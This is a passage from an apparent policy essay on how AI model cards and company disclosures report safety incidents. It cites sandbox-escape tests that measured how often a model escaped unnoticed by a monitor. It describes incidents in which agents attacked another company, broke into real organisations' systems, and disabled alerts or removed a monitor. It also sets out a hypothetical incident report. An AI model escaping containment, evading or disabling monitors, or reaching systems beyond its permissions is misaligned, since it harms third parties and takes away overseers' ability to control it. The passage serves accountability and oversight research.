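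AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total. If Mythos 5.2 refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest sandbox. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

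This result is compatible with Anthropic's 3.1% because AISI measured whether the model could escape unnoticed when told to try, while Anthropic measured how often the model went outside its limits during other tasks. A card should report both, since a company that expects few attempts still needs to know whether its monitor would catch one.

### Unreliable assurances or a working system of correction

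| | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic's four incidents | Weakened monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim beforehand** | Safeguards during development for Critical models | No earlier public claim about isolating these tests cited; prompts stated there was no internet access | Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools |
| **What happened** | About 700 agents attacked another company | Models broke into real organisations' systems | Two agents disabled alerts or removed a monitor |
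| **When found or disclosed** | Security response from 5 July; disclosed 21 July | Found about three to seven months after the earliest cases | Disclosed in the month it happened |
| **What changed** | Wider monitoring, stronger isolation, training pauses | Live monitoring, new tests, rules for partners | Stronger internal protections |

Sceptics can point out that the companies' tests and monitors did not prevent these events and some of the companies' first explanations were wrong. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

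The companies can reply that disclosure led to improvements. OpenAI's report prompted Anthropic's search, preparing material for METR exposed the fourth incident, and OpenAI's expanded monitoring caught the September connection within minutes. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. If they are right, companies can fix much of the problem without first solving alignment.

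The sceptics have the better argument about assurances given before an incident, which were often too narrow or vague to be false and so poorly protected anyone relying on them. The companies' defenders are right that later claims became easier to check and that some detection became faster. But companies chose what to search for and what to publish, and the October cases happened after two rounds of improvements. A good correction makes a company's next report more believable, but it doesn't show that the company's next safeguard will work.

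### What a card should report about incidents

In its disclosure policy, OpenAI promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. But the six-day limit applies to incidents that are "ready for disclosure", so an outsider needs to know when the company found the incident and when the incident became ready. One of the six incidents it disclosed in September had happened the previous October, and an eleven-month wait like that could still meet the six-day limit if the incident became "ready" just before publication.

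Here is how Larch might report an incident involving its coding agent.

| Item | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Earlier claim | Our card for Model 4.0 stated that agents in tests could not reach the internet. |
| Event | One agent reached a supplier's server and copied 40 customer records. |
| Dates | It began on 3 March 2026. We found it on 9 June, stopped the tests that day, told the supplier on 10 June and published this entry on 18 June. |
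| Time to detection | 98 days. For our five other incidents and near misses since January, the longest was six days. |
| How we found it | A researcher noticed it while reading old transcripts. Our monitor had missed it. |
| Search for others | We searched 48,000 of 50,000 test runs with a program and read 500 by hand. We had not kept records of the other 2,000. |
| Near misses | In four other tests, an agent found an open connection but did not use it. |
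| Change | We closed the connections and now check them before every test. An outside firm confirmed this on 1 July. |
| Correction | We withdraw the earlier claim. We also wrote on 18 June that the agent thought the server was simulated. Further tests do not support that. |

The near misses matter because they show that containment failed four more times, even though nobody was harmed. The search also needs its own line, because a low count could result from a poor search. The average time to detection leaves out every incident a company has not found.

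Larch could reduce this uncertainty by staging harmless breaches without telling the staff who watch for them. It could then publish how many the staff caught and the typical and longest times to detect and stop them. If the staff caught all of 60 independent breaches, Larch could say with 95% confidence that they would miss fewer than about one in twenty breaches of the same kind. A model that tries to hide its actions would be harder to catch, so some staged breaches should include false records and misleading reasoning.
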